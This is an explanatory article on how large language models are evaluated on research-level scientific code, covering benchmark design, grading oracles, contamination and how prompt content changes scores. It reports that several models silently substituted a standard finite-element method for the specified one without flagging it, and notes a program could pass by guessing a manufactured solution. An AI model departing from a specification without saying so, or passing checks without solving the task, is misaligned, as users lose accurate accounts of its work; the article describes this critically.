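# Evaluating large language models on research-level scientific code: designing tasks, grading solutions and interpreting results

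## What these evaluations test and the ideas they rest on

Evaluations of large language models on scientific code measure how well the models write the kinds of programs scientists use to simulate physical processes and calculate numerical results. An evaluator gives the model a problem, such as working out how a metal plate bends under a load or how long a planet's orbit stays stable. The evaluator then runs the model's code, reads it, or does both, and scores the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of grading the answers.

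In an early example, *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, the astrophysicists Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) gave 47 problems to OpenAI's GPT-4. They found no solution fully satisfactory, but would have given about 40% of them a passing grade. In November 2026, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reported that the best of 15 models wrote correct code in 87.1% of its attempts at 17 engineering tasks. The problems and grading in the two studies differ too much for these figures to show how much models have improved. It is even harder to tell what either figure means for a scientist who wants to hand over the coding and not check it. Much of that difficulty comes from the nature of scientific programs.

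### From an equation to a program

Many laws of physics are differential equations that relate how fast a quantity changes in time to how it varies from place to place. Engineers use such equations to model stress in solids, the flow of fluids and the spread of heat. The solution can be written as a formula only in simple cases. In other cases, a program has to approximate it. The standard way is to discretise the equation, which means replacing the continuous quantity with numbers at a finite set of points, and the equation with arithmetic on those numbers.

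Heat spreading along a thin rod is one of the simple cases, which makes it a useful example. Let the rod run from x = 0 to x = 1, and let u(x, t) be its temperature at position x and time t. The equation is

u_t = D u_xx

where u_t is the rate at which the temperature changes, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile, and D is a constant that sets how quickly heat spreads. In words, a point hotter than the average of its surroundings cools, and a colder one warms. Take D = 0.1, keep both ends at temperature zero, and start with the profile sin(πx), a single hump with height 1 in the middle.

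The curvature of sin(πx) is −π² times sin(πx) itself. The hump therefore keeps its shape and only shrinks, and the exact solution is

u(x, t) = exp(−Dπ²t) sin(πx).

At the mid-point of the rod, at t = 1, the temperature is exp(−0.1π²) = 0.3727.

A program can get close to this number without the formula. The method in *Numerical Solution of the Diffusion Equation*, a set of course notes from Drexel University, seeks the temperature only at positions Δx apart and at times Δt apart. The change over one time step, divided by Δt, stands in for u_t, and a comparison of each point with its two neighbours stands in for u_xx. After some rearrangement the equation becomes a rule for the next temperature at point j:

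new u_j = u_j + (DΔt/Δx²)(u_{j+1} − 2u_j + u_{j−1}).

With Δx = 0.1 and Δt = 0.01, the factor in front of the second bracket is 0.1. The mid-point starts at 1 and its neighbours at 0.9511, so the first step lowers the mid-point to 0.9902. After a hundred steps the program gives 0.3739, while the exact value is 0.3727. The difference comes from approximating a continuous process with ten intervals and a hundred steps, not from a bug in the code.

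Research programs apply the same idea to three-dimensional shapes, to materials whose response depends on past deformation, and to equations that the program can only solve by repeatedly improving a guess. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies from before 2013, describes how scientists build a discretised model, turn it into an algorithm and then implement it in code. Faults can enter at every stage, and a subtle one can change the output without crashing the program.

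### Models, agents and what decides a grade

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. It responds to a written request, or prompt, by generating text piece by piece, and that text can be code. In the simplest kind of evaluation, single-pass generation, the model writes its code in one response and cannot run it. GPT-4 worked under these conditions in 2023. An agent is a model with tools that let it run a program, look at the output and revise its work before submitting it. The harness is the software that supplies those tools and sets limits, such as how many steps the agent may take.

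Graders usually compare a model's answer with a reference solution, which is an answer or a piece of code that the benchmark's authors wrote or checked themselves. A reference solution is one kind of test oracle, the general term for whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. An exact formula or an expert's judgement can also serve as an oracle. Because numerical answers are approximate, a test also needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that it still accepts.

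For the rod, the formula can serve as the oracle. An output of 0.3739 passes with a tolerance of 0.01 but fails with a tolerance of 0.001, even though the code is correct. Grading correct code as wrong is a false rejection. The looser tolerance can lead to a false acceptance, in which wrong code is graded as correct, because a program that prints 0.37 without calculating anything would also pass.

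### Why ordinary software tests fit badly

Programmers who test scientific code rarely know the exact correct output, unlike those who test a sorting routine, where any list other than the correctly sorted one is wrong. Kanewala and Bieman count even the choice of a tolerance, meaning how far a result may differ from the expected value, among the difficulties of testing scientific software, because computers round floating-point numbers at every step of a calculation. This rounding can also hide a real fault.

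Sound programs can also use different methods. One may treat the rod with finite differences, as above, and another with finite elements, which assemble the solution from simple pieces. Both will give answers near 0.3727, with different small errors. A test that checks only the final temperature can accept both, but a test that also prescribes the method may not. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark from the AI developer ByteDance and Princeton University, takes many of its problems from real research software, along with tests that came with the original changes. Its reviewers describe a test that capped the number of iterations so strictly that it rejected valid repairs. They removed such requirements where they found them, but still list imperfect tests first among the benchmark's limitations.

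Ali-Dib and Menou went further and gave up on unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers usually write. They read the code instead, since a range of outputs could count as a satisfactory answer to their problems. Their reasoning holds for a question such as how heavy an extra planet between Jupiter and Neptune could be and still keep a stable orbit, because the answer depends on the planet's location, which is not given.

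This holds less well elsewhere. One of their problems is similar to the rod problem, with the same length and the same D, but it starts from a narrower, bell-shaped hump, has "outflow" conditions at the ends, and asks when the peak falls to a tenth of its initial height. The question has a single answer once outflow is defined. If the ends stay at zero, the peak reaches a tenth at about t = 1.8. But in marking another problem with the same wording, the two authors took outflow to mean that the profile is flat at the ends. In a rod where heat only diffuses, that condition seals the heat in, so the temperature evens out at about 0.32 and the peak never falls to a tenth. Part of the trouble is therefore the wording, which a problem-writer can fix by specifying more, but that does some of the scientist's thinking for the model.

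Clearer wording doesn't help when nobody knows the correct answer. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* described programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the correct output is too hard to be practical. Kanewala and Bieman found the oracle problem throughout scientific software, some of which scientists write because they don't know the answer. Their review mentions an experiment in which several programs for geoscientists produced results that all looked reasonable but were essentially different. It also mentions scientists who thought they had to change their physical model but later traced the problem to small faults in the code.

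Simulation specialists have a partial remedy, which they divide into verification and validation. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) defines verification as comparing the computed solution with known solutions, and validation as comparing it with experimental data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as checking that the equations are solved correctly, and validation as checking that they are the right ones to solve. Checking the rod program against 0.3727 is verification. A real rod might also lose heat through its sides, in which case the program would fail validation even if it matched the formula.

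The benchmarks mostly do verification, since they compare code with formulas, reference solutions and stored results, and seldom with new measurements. When a problem leaves the model to choose the physics, as some of the 2023 problems do, it also tests whether the model chooses the correct equations.

Verification needs known solutions, but many problems have no exact formula for the solution. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020), a study of programs for very fast gas flows, notes that exact solutions cover only a small part of the problems to which such a program applies. Testers can get around this with a manufactured solution, which means picking a function and then adding a term to the equation so that the function solves it. For the rod, a tester could pick x(1 − x)e^(−t), which is zero at both ends. Substituting it into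 u_t − 0.1u_xx gives the term to add, e^(−t)(0.2 − x + x²). A correct program that solves the rod equation with this term as a heat source, starting from the matching initial profile, must return something close to the chosen function. The technique is good at exposing faults in a solver, but it cannot confirm the solver's answer to the scientist's original question.

### Three meanings of "research-level"

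Authors use "research-level" to mean different things. Ali-Dib and Menou wrote questions that could appear on a take-home final exam for doctoral students who had just completed a graduate course with a computing component. They graded the answers as if students had about half an hour per question and could consult books. Such questions are short and require the student to supply much of the physics, but the answer does not have to fit into an existing program.

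*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) draws mainly on scripts that scientists wrote for their own daily use, many of which had been used for published papers. It has 80 main problems, most of them with several steps. At the time, the best model solved 4.6% of the main problems in the test set under the conditions that Tian and colleagues considered most realistic. They treat a script's use in publications as demonstrating that it is robust and correct. Such use is some evidence of this, but Kanewala and Bieman report that software faults have forced scientists to retract published work, so a script used for a paper can still be an unreliable standard for grading solutions.

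A script of that kind only has to work for its author and the question at hand, whereas production software has to keep working for other people for years. Changing such software is also a different job from writing something new. *AInsteinBench* tests whether agents can do it, using 244 tasks from six packages, including PySCF for quantum chemistry and the Einstein Toolkit for relativistic astrophysics. In some tasks the agent has to fix a fault that the maintainers had already fixed, and in others it has to reimplement a component that has been removed. The agent first has to find the relevant code, and nearly every task took at least 20 steps. In AMReX, a package for simulations on adaptive grids, the median task involves five files. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, resolved 44.0% of the tasks. The benchmark still leaves out a good deal of production work, because every task has to run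 on a few processors, which rules out long simulations and GPU code.

The engineering tasks of Hamdi and colleagues fit none of these descriptions well. Their prompts specify both the physical problem and the numerical formulation, so they test whether a model can carry out a demanding method that someone else has chosen. A model could do that well and still choose the wrong physics in an exam question or fail to navigate PySCF's source code.

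### Who wants these measurements

Scientists and engineers want to know when they can rely on code written by language models. Hamdi and colleagues think language models could automate the implementation of computational models, and they aim more broadly to assess what a language model would need before it could take responsibility for the computational part of a project. The consequences of an error vary enormously. Oberkampf and Trucano thought in 2002 that a misleading fluid simulation in a research paper had comparatively no impact, in contrast to the failure of a nuclear plant's containment building, which nobody can test at full scale. Benchmarks normally count every failure equally, however serious its consequences would be.

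Benchmark authors and AI developers have their own reasons for wanting these evaluations. Tian and colleagues wanted a test that was harder and closer to real work, because models had begun to score so high on older tests that the results no longer separated the best of them, a problem known as saturation. They also hoped to draw AI research towards science, which they thought had gained less from language models, partly for lack of commercial incentive. ByteDance trains models, and those it tested on *AInsteinBench* included its own Doubao Seed 1.8, which resolved 36.7% of the tasks.

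Ali-Dib and Menou add a safety reason. An AI agent that could reliably simulate the physical world could also predict it, and so act on better information. They suggest that simulation ability might therefore become one of the factors developers weigh before releasing an agent, but they discuss this only briefly and propose no threshold. Their study also gives only indirect evidence of this ability, because GPT-4 could not run its code and they did not systematically run it either. An evaluation meant to inform a release decision would have to test the agent with the tools it will have in use and check its predictions against what actually happens.

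## Choosing and writing the problems

A benchmark author must first decide how open a problem may be. Ali-Dib and Menou sorted physics problems into four classes and used the classes as a rough guide when writing their own problems. Their published list includes examples of all four classes but groups the problems by software package.

A Class I problem has one definite answer, such as the date when Uranus will next be at its closest point to the Sun. The answer to a Class II problem depends on one or more parameters, so it is a curve or a table. One example is to calculate how heavy the exoplanet WASP-47b would need to be to make the orbit of its neighbour WASP-47e unstable within 100 years, as a function of eccentricity (how elongated an orbit is).

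Class III problems leave part of the physics implicit. In one, the solver must work out how far from Jupiter the moon Io could orbit and still have active volcanoes. The solver has to know, without being told, that Io's heat comes from tides, as Jupiter's gravity flexes the moon, and decide how to model this. Class IV problems cover situations that rarely appear in the literature and may never occur in nature, although the laws of physics still apply to them. One example is a star made entirely of helium in a universe where gravity is twice as strong as in ours.

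Most AI benchmarks use only Class I problems because a computer can check thousands of solutions against definite answers without an expert's help. But most research questions have no definite answer at first, and several answers may be acceptable until further work and argument bring a field to a consensus. Ali-Dib and Menou expect doctoral students to cope with Classes I to III and possibly IV, so a benchmark of only Class I problems leaves out much of what a doctorate trains people to do.

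It isn't always obvious which class a problem belongs to. Another of their prompts asks for the age at which the helium core of a 2.76-solar-mass star reaches 0.6 solar masses. This sounds like Class I, but the prompt specifies only that the star's metallicity, its share of elements heavier than helium, differs from the Sun's, and each possible value gives a different age. Some Class II problems, though, are easy to mark automatically. The problem's writer only has to fix the range of the parameters and compare the whole table of results, as SciCode does in an example below.

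### Writing problems from scratch

The 2023 set has 47 problems. Twenty use Dedalus, a package for solving differential equations, and cover diffusion, waves and advection (the transport of a substance by a flow). Eleven use REBOUND, which tracks bodies moving under gravity, and eleven use MESA, which models the inside of a star as it ages. The other five use SciPy, a general numerical library, to study the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour.

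Ali-Dib and Menou chose these packages because they are open source, well documented, widely used and familiar to them both. They also reasoned that GPT-4 had probably seen many scripts for these packages in training, so its failures would reflect its grasp of physics more than its coding. This worked only in part, since GPT-4 still invented functions that don't exist and couldn't write MESA's settings files with the correct syntax. Because established packages do the heavy numerical work, the problems can be about migrating planets, but they hardly test whether a model can write a solver.

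The prompts leave out the planets' initial orbits wherever possible, so the model has to recall them. The harder MESA problems also require the model to write extra physics in Fortran. Some prompts contain distractions, such as a fictitious planet between Jupiter and Neptune with the name of a real exoplanet, HD 189733b, and a star with a mass of 3.14159 Suns. The distractions had no obvious effect on GPT-4's output.

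Using a human marker also allows for questions that are hard to grade against a stored answer. In one advection problem, a source steadily adds material to a flow, and the model has to work out how much stronger the source must be for the system to reach its steady state twice as fast. The equation is linear, so doubling the source doubles the change at every moment but doesn't affect the timing. The correct answer is therefore that no source strength would work, and an expert can give credit for it. It is unclear from the list of problems whether the question was meant to be impossible.

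Designing the problems and the marking scheme took only about 20 hours, or some 25 minutes per problem, but the set reflects the interests of two people, who call it more illustrative than representative. It also contains small errors. For example, one problem describes an all-helium star with the Sun's metallicity, which would require heavier elements.

### Turning scientists' scripts into problems

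SciCode involved many more people. Tian and colleagues asked the scientists who contributed scripts to divide the 80 main problems into 338 subproblems, each of which requires one Python function. Half of the main problems have three subproblems or fewer, and the longest has 15. Physics accounts for 37 of the 80 and materials science for 13, while biology has only eight.

Scientists write a lot of code to clean data, fit curves and draw plots, but Tian and colleagues wanted tasks that depend heavily on scientific knowledge. They therefore concentrated on numerical methods, simulations and the calculations that turn raw data into physical quantities. A few problems reproduce methods behind Nobel Prizes, including one on how neutrinos change type as they pass through matter. This selection makes the benchmark harder and less representative than a random sample of scientists' coding tasks would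 be.

The reference solutions use only common libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and SymPy, so the model has to write the scientific part itself and can't call a specialised package. This is the opposite of the choice made in 2023. The restriction makes the code easier to install and run, but a scientist with the same question might well use a specialised package.

Each problem has two kinds of test. Numerical tests run the model's function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with those of the reference solution. Because these tests cannot reveal a mistake in the reference solution, the contributors also wrote domain-specific tests, which check the code against a published result or an exact formula.

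One of these uses the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and have less energy when neighbours agree. When the grid is cold, most of the magnets line up, and when it is hot they don't. The physicist Lars Onsager solved the model exactly for an infinite square grid in 1944. The change comes at

kT/J = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269,

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours. A correct simulation on a large grid should show the change near this value. Suppose that the code counted every pair of neighbours twice. All the energies would double, and the change would move to about 4.54. If the reference solution contained the same mistake, the numerical tests would accept it, but the comparison with Onsager's result would expose it.

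Every problem then went through three rounds of checks:

1. At least two scientists from the same field examined the question, the solution and the domain-specific tests.
2. A scientist from a different field read the question to see whether it was clear and complete, for example whether it gave all the constants.
3. GPT-4 attempted the subproblems. The scientists studied its errors, redesigned tests that let wrong code through and reworded anything ambiguous.

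The third round was poorly suited to finding tests that were too strict. When a model rarely finds the correct solution, its wrong answers can expose tests that are too lenient, but a failure caused by an overly strict test looks like the model's own mistake. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later found many overly strict tests, and this weakness may help explain why they survived. Tian and colleagues mention in a footnote that most of the problems were too hard for even the best models, so they often simplified them or added background while revising. The difficulty of SciCode therefore partly reflects what models could do in 2024.

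### A SciCode problem from start to finish

Tian and colleagues print one problem in full, about the Haldane model, which describes electrons hopping between the sites of a honeycomb lattice. Depending on the model's parameters, the material is either an ordinary insulator or one that conducts along its edges. An integer called the Chern number is 0 for the ordinary insulator and +1 or −1 for the other kind, depending on which way the edge current runs.

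The main task is to map how the Chern number varies with two parameters, m/t₂ and φ. Here m is the energy offset between the lattice's two types of site, t₂ is the strength of hops between second-nearest neighbours, and φ is the phase that electrons pick up on those hops. Another constant, t₁, is the strength of hops between nearest neighbours. The language model has to write three functions.

The first function takes a wavevector k, which describes how an electron wave varies across the lattice, and returns a two-by-two matrix called the Hamiltonian. This matrix determines the energies that the electron can have. It is a sum of four standard matrices, and most of the interesting physics is in the coefficient of the last one,

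d₃ = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(k·bᵢ),

where the sum runs over three vectors bᵢ that connect second-nearest neighbours. A wrong sign in front of the second term would produce a neat, plausible map with +1 and −1 swapped.

The second function calculates the Chern number for one choice of settings. The background text for this step follows a method published in 2005. The program divides the space of wavevectors into small squares with side δ and calculates how much the phase of the electron's state changes around each square. It then adds these changes and divides the sum by 2π.

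The third function repeats this for N values of m/t₂ from −6 to 6 and N values of φ from −π to π. It needs little more than two nested loops. With N = 40, as in the published example, it returns 1,600 Chern numbers.

The domain-specific test compares the map with the one in Haldane's 1988 paper. When m = 0, the Chern number should be +1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ, and changing t₁ should make no difference. This is a good check because a short calculation gives the borders on the map. The Chern number can change only where the gap between the two energies closes, which happens where d₃ and two other coefficients, d₁ and d₂, are all zero. d₁ and d₂ are both zero only at two distinct wavevectors, where the sum of sines is ±3√3/2. Setting d₃ to zero there gives the borders m/t₂ = ±3√3 sin φ. These curves reach about ±5.2, so a sweep from −6 to 6 captures the whole region. t₁ doesn't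 affect the borders because it only multiplies d₁ and d₂.

Even this careful specification leaves open how to handle partial squares at the edge of the grid. In the published example, δ is 2π/30 and the lattice spacing is 1, so the suggested rectangle of wavevectors is 20 squares high but about 17.3 squares wide. Two correct programs could treat the leftover strip differently and return slightly different numbers. Both would fit the function's description, which specifies a real number "close to an integer", but a test with a tight tolerance would accept only one of them.

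Dividing the work into steps shows where a model goes wrong, which a single grade for the whole program would not. But it also means that a scientist has already planned the program. A researcher who started with only the question of when such a material conducts along its edges would have to think of calculating Chern numbers and work out how.

### Generating problems from templates

Writing problems by hand is slow, and software can do much of it. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has 645 instances of a single task: writing a program that solves a given differential equation with finite elements. Its developers first chose 11 families of equations, including heat flow, elasticity and waves, and 14 types of domain, including a square, a gear and a dumbbell. They then used structured templates and a language model to produce candidate problems. Automatic checks tested whether the formulas were readable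 and the labels consistent, and a trial run tested whether the reference and the grading code worked. The developers discarded any candidate that failed.

For 536 of the instances, the reference is a manufactured solution, a function that the developers chose. The model receives the equation with its added term and the initial and boundary conditions, but not this function.

The remaining 109 instances have no known formula, so their references come from simulations with finer meshes and stricter settings. The developers kept such an instance only if this simulation differed from a standard one by less than 5%, and if successive refinements brought the results closer together. These checks show that the simulations converge, but not that they converge to the solution of the intended equation, so they would miss a wrong boundary condition used in both simulations. The 536 exact cases make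 a general fault in the solvers less likely, but can't rule out a mistake in a particular instance.

Templates can produce many problems, and for most instances they give an exact measure of the error. They also make it easy to set the same problem for different software. All 645 instances are available for the DOLFINx library, 510 for Firedrake and 313 for deal.II, which uses C++. However, nobody needed the answers to these problems. Every instance is a Class I problem in which someone else has already done the physical modelling, and the developers note that the set lacks the complexity of industrial work, such as large simulations of fluids interacting with structures.

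Another weakness of manufactured solutions is that a model may be able to guess them. In the manufactured version of the rod problem, the starting profile is x(1 − x) and the heat source fades as e^(−t), so x(1 − x)e^(−t) is an obvious guess, and a line of algebra confirms it. A program that only evaluated this formula would be accurate and extremely fast without solving anything numerically.

### Taking functions from published code

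*MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from 285 recent papers with public code. Most appeared in *Nature Communications*, and the rest were highlighted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Annotators found functions that carried out a central algorithm of a paper, removed their bodies, and wrote a description and a set of tests for each. The model receives extracts from the paper and the surrounding code, and has to write the missing body. There are 624 such functions, averaging 54 lines.

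This took 21 annotators about 1,400 hours, or a little over two hours per function. Two experts reviewed each problem. Of the 658 original candidates, 54 needed revision or removal, and 34 of those were left out of the benchmark. The annotators skipped code that was poorly documented or mixed several languages, as well as functions with too many dependencies. These rules are sensible for writing reliable tests, but they favour tidy code, and a lot of scientific code is untidy. The tests also use the published function as the standard, so a model that follows the paper's description can fail if the function departs from it.

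The set has 488 functions in Python, 92 in R and 44 in C or C++, whereas SciCode uses only Python. No model working in a single pass solved more than six of the 44 C and C++ functions. GPT-5.4 solved five and a small Qwen model solved six, even though GPT-5.4 scored 63.3% in Python and the Qwen model scored 45.9%. When scores depend so little on a model's general ability, the way the problems are presented is probably the cause. For example, the model may need definitions from files that it can't see. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results fit this explanation, since its score on these functions rose from 11.4% to 79.5% when it worked as an agent that could open other files and run code.

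Xia and colleagues also tested people, which helps show whether the problems are fair. Six specialists each attempted five problems from their own discipline. They solved 60% without outside help and 86.7% when they could consult books and the internet. After seeing the reference solutions and revising their wrong answers, they reached 93.3%, with two of the 30 answers still failing. Those may have been slips, or the tests may have been too narrow. Because there was only one specialist per discipline, we can infer little about which fields are harder.

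### Keeping answers out of the model's reach

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can access them during the test. The model can then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on a new problem. Familiarity with the tools does not count as contamination. Ali-Dib and Menou wanted GPT-4 to have seen plenty of REBOUND scripts, as any student in the field would have, but they had to avoid setting problems whose solutions it had already seen.

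As a precaution, they wrote original problems. The training data of the GPT-4 version they tested ended in September 2021, and they ran the test in October 2023, so material written for the study could not have been in it. This is strong protection, but only until publication. The paper prints all 47 problems, along with several of GPT-4's solutions and comments on their mistakes, and the training data of any later model may include it.

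SciCode relies on scripts that scientists had mostly kept private. Tian and colleagues state that the problems do not overlap with public datasets, but they report no check of this. Even if the scripts were private, much of the science was already published. The Haldane model and the method for calculating its Chern numbers, for example, had both been in print for years, and a language model trained on someone else's implementation would be considerably more likely to solve the problem.

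Authors can also hide the answers. SciCode publishes reference code for 15 development problems, which researchers can use for practice, and takes its scores from the other 65. It releases the numerical targets separately from the code, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code review, used this separation to keep the tests hidden from the models it examined. *PDEAgent-Bench* leaves reference solutions out of the prompt. These measures stop a model from reading the answers during a test, but public files can still end up in the next model's training data.

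The functions in *MMSciCode* are the most exposed because the original code is in public repositories. The papers date from 2024 or later, but models released in 2026 could still have trained on the code. Xia and colleagues kept the final tests from the agents, but an agent with web access could look up the missing function without seeing a test.

SciCode's faults provide some indirect evidence on whether its precautions worked. Some stored answers were wrong, and others depended on a choice not specified in the question. A model that had memorised these answers would have passed those steps anyway. Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark and analysed four models in detail. The models passed 164 subproblems that they had failed before, and every gain traced back to a documented correction. The models were evidently not reproducing the stored answers on those steps, though they may still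 have seen correct solutions to others.

Training data can also lower a score. One SciCode problem specifies an unusual version of a standard finite-element method. When Hu and colleagues withheld the scientific background, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all used the textbook version instead of the specified one, without flagging the change. Problem-writers could test for this tendency by changing one important detail of a familiar problem and checking whether the model's solution follows the changed problem or the familiar one.

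A more direct test for contamination would give a model both the published problems and new ones of equal difficulty. A clearly lower score on the new problems would suggest that memorization had helped with the published ones. New problems are easy to make from templates, but for SciCode, someone would have to ask the scientists for more scripts.

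## Deciding what the model is told

How much help an evaluator gives a model with a problem changes what the score measures. In the heated-rod example, if the prompt only asks how warm the mid-point is at t = 1, the model has to recall the heat equation, discretise it and write the program. It also has to choose a stable time step. The simple method described earlier becomes unstable when DΔt/Δx² exceeds one half, which for Δx = 0.1 limits the time step to 0.05. If the evaluator adds the update rule and this limit, the model only has to turn a formula into code. If the evaluator also supplies a working function for one time step, the model has to write little more than a loop that calls it.

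Benchmark authors make this choice separately for scientific theory, code from earlier steps, helper functions and library versions.

### Scientific background

Every SciCode prompt describes the next step and gives the header of the function to write, the code for earlier steps and a list of permitted libraries. The evaluator can add scientific background written by a scientist, which explains the theory and often gives the formulas. When the prompt omits this background, Tian and colleagues instruct the model to write the necessary background as a comment before the code. They see this as testing scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding. Supplying the background shifts the emphasis to coding and following instructions.

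In their 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three of the 65 main problems (4.6%) without background and eight (12.3%) with it. GPT-4o solved one without it and six with it. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than current ones and faulty tests lowered the scores in both settings.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 after correcting the faults they had found in SciCode's specifications and tests. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

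| Model | Main problems, with background | Main problems, without | Subproblems, with background | Subproblems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6 | 65.6 | 95.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5 | 51.6 | 97.2 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 57.8 | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 78.1 | 46.4 | 90.2 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 68.8 | 40.6 | 83.7 | 62.8 |

Without background, GPT-5.5 solved 16 fewer of the 64 remaining main problems, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 23 fewer. The losses on subproblems are smaller because a single failed step fails the whole main problem. The ranking of the models also depends on the setting, as Gemini solved six more main problems than Claude Opus 4.8 with background but four fewer without it. The gap of four could be chance, since each of these scores comes from a single run.

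### Why models do worse without it

To see what the background contributes, Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 failed without the background and passed with it. They identified four recurring causes among the failures they attributed to the models, with an example of each.

**Derivations the models did not reconstruct.** Problem 32 concerns a row of tiny particles in laser traps, where light scattered by one particle pushes on the others. The frequency at which particle i vibrates is

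Ωᵢ = √((kᵢ + Σkᵢⱼ)/m),

where kᵢ is the stiffness of its trap, the kᵢⱼ are its couplings to the other particles, and m is its mass. Suppose that m = 1, the trap stiffness is 1 and the couplings add up to 0.2. The frequency is then √1.2, or about 1.10. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the trap stiffness, which would give 0.45. GPT-5.5 left out the shift due to the couplings, which would give 1.00, and Gemini doubled the trap stiffness, which would give 1.48. The background takes the model through the derivation from the forces to the final matrix.

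In Problem 54, the finite-element problem mentioned earlier, all three models replaced an unusual formulation with the standard one. The method, SUPG, adds a term to the equations to suppress false oscillations when a flow carries a substance along much faster than it diffuses. The problem statement already contained the unusual equations, and the background repeats them at the point where the model has to use them. This is an awkward test case because the original specification also contradicted the reference solution. Still, if the stated equations seem wrong, a model should flag them instead of solving different ones without comment.

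**A missing specialist fact**

Problem 69 involves light bouncing straight back from a stack of electron layers. The models took the change in the light's wavenumber to be k, but it is 2k, because the light arrives with k and leaves with −k. Hu and colleagues class this as specialist knowledge, though a student could work it out by drawing arrows for the incoming and outgoing light.

Problem 79 uses a Nosé–Hoover chain, a thermostat made of extra variables that keep a simulated particle at a chosen temperature. The program should advance the thermostat by half a time step, move the particle by a full step, and then advance the thermostat by the other half. The models chose the right scheme but made isolated bookkeeping mistakes, such as halving the half-step again. The program would still run, but with a time step of 0.01, the thermostat would advance by 0.0025 each time instead of 0.005.

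Hu and colleagues interpret these failures as gaps in knowledge. Their evidence is that the two DeepSeek models lost 21 to 22 percentage points on subproblems, compared with 10 to 17 for the other three. That fits their interpretation, but it could also arise because weaker models make more slips. The models already had the equations in problem 54 and the method in problem 79, so background evidently also works as a reminder and as a check on the code. Without a count of how many of the 31 failures had each cause, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from missing knowledge.

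Some of the loss may also come from a flaw in the benchmark, because the background can contain details that a model couldn't infer from scientific knowledge. One step in a problem about proteins binding to DNA asks for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The expected answer, 7.50, uses natural logarithms, but logarithms to base 2 are also common and would give 10.82. The audit log records that the base was clarified in the background text, so a model that isn't shown this text seems to have to guess.

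Theory and specification are also hard to separate in two of the four examples. For problem 32, the formula for trap stiffness is listed in the log as something the original specification should have included, but in the analysis of causes it is listed as part of a derivation that models failed to reconstruct. For problem 79, according to the log, the original wording caused a factor-of-two error in the thermostat's time step, but the analysis lists almost the same error as the models' mistake. The two judgements can be consistent if the corrected wording is clear, but another auditor might well have separated theory from specification differently.

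### Code from earlier steps

The evaluator also has to decide whether the later steps of a SciCode problem build on the reference solutions to earlier steps or on the model's own attempts. Tian and colleagues used the model's own code in their main results because this is more realistic and lets errors accumulate.

Suppose that in the Haldane problem a model gets a sign wrong in the first function, the Hamiltonian, but writes the other two correctly. With the reference Hamiltonian in place, the second and third functions pass and the model gets two subproblems out of three, but with its own Hamiltonian, the Chern numbers have the wrong sign and all three fail. Supplying reference code therefore assesses each step more fairly, while carrying over the model's code shows what a user would end up with.

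A model that gets the first step wrong fails the main problem whether or not it is then shown reference code for that step. Reference code can raise the main-problem score only by showing the model how the earlier parts work. This can help considerably. For example, some of SciCode's quantum-information problems originally didn't specify whether to number the parts of a system from zero or from one, but a model could find the answer in a reference function.

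Tian and colleagues tested this in 2024 by plotting the success of three models against the number of earlier reference solutions in prompts that left out the background. Success generally rose with the number of solutions, except at seven, and began to fall beyond nine. They suggest that the earlier solutions served as worked examples and that the models may have struggled with very long prompts. But the plot compares different subproblems, not the same ones with more or less help. The results beyond nine come from a few long problems, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

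It isn't entirely clear whether the 2026 figures come from models building on reference solutions or on their own earlier code. Hu and colleagues write that a later step may call the reference functions, but they also trace some failures to an earlier step, which suggests that models' own mistakes carried forward. Anyone comparing SciCode scores from two sources should check this as well as the background setting.

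### Helper functions

Helper functions are finished pieces of code that the model can call without having to write them. FEM-Bench, the finite-element benchmark that Hamdi and colleagues extended, labels each task with a tier according to how many of them the model receives:

- **T0:** the reference solution uses no helpers, so there are none to supply.
- **T1:** the model receives all the helpers that the reference solution uses.
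- **T2:** the model receives some of them.
- **T3:** the model receives none and has to write everything itself.

The function the model must write, its interface, and the description of the physics and method all stay the same from T1 to T3. Withholding helpers therefore removes code but not theory, although a helper can contain a good deal of specialist knowledge.

One task, on the bending of a thin plate, exists at all three of these tiers. Its reference solution has five helpers. One of them calculates the shape functions, the formulas that describe how the plate bends within each small triangle of the mesh. Fifteen models made five attempts each at every tier, without running their code. Adding up their results gives:

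| Helpers supplied | Successful attempts out of 75 |
|---|---|
| All five (T1) | 73 |
| Only the shape functions (T2) | 53 |
| None (T3) | 6 |

One helper accounts for most of the difference. When Hamdi and colleagues set the shape functions as a separate task, only four of 75 attempts succeeded. Together, the three versions show that most models can assemble the analysis but can't write this element. An evaluator who ran only T1 would conclude that nearly every model can analyse a bending plate, and one who ran only T3 would conclude that almost none can.

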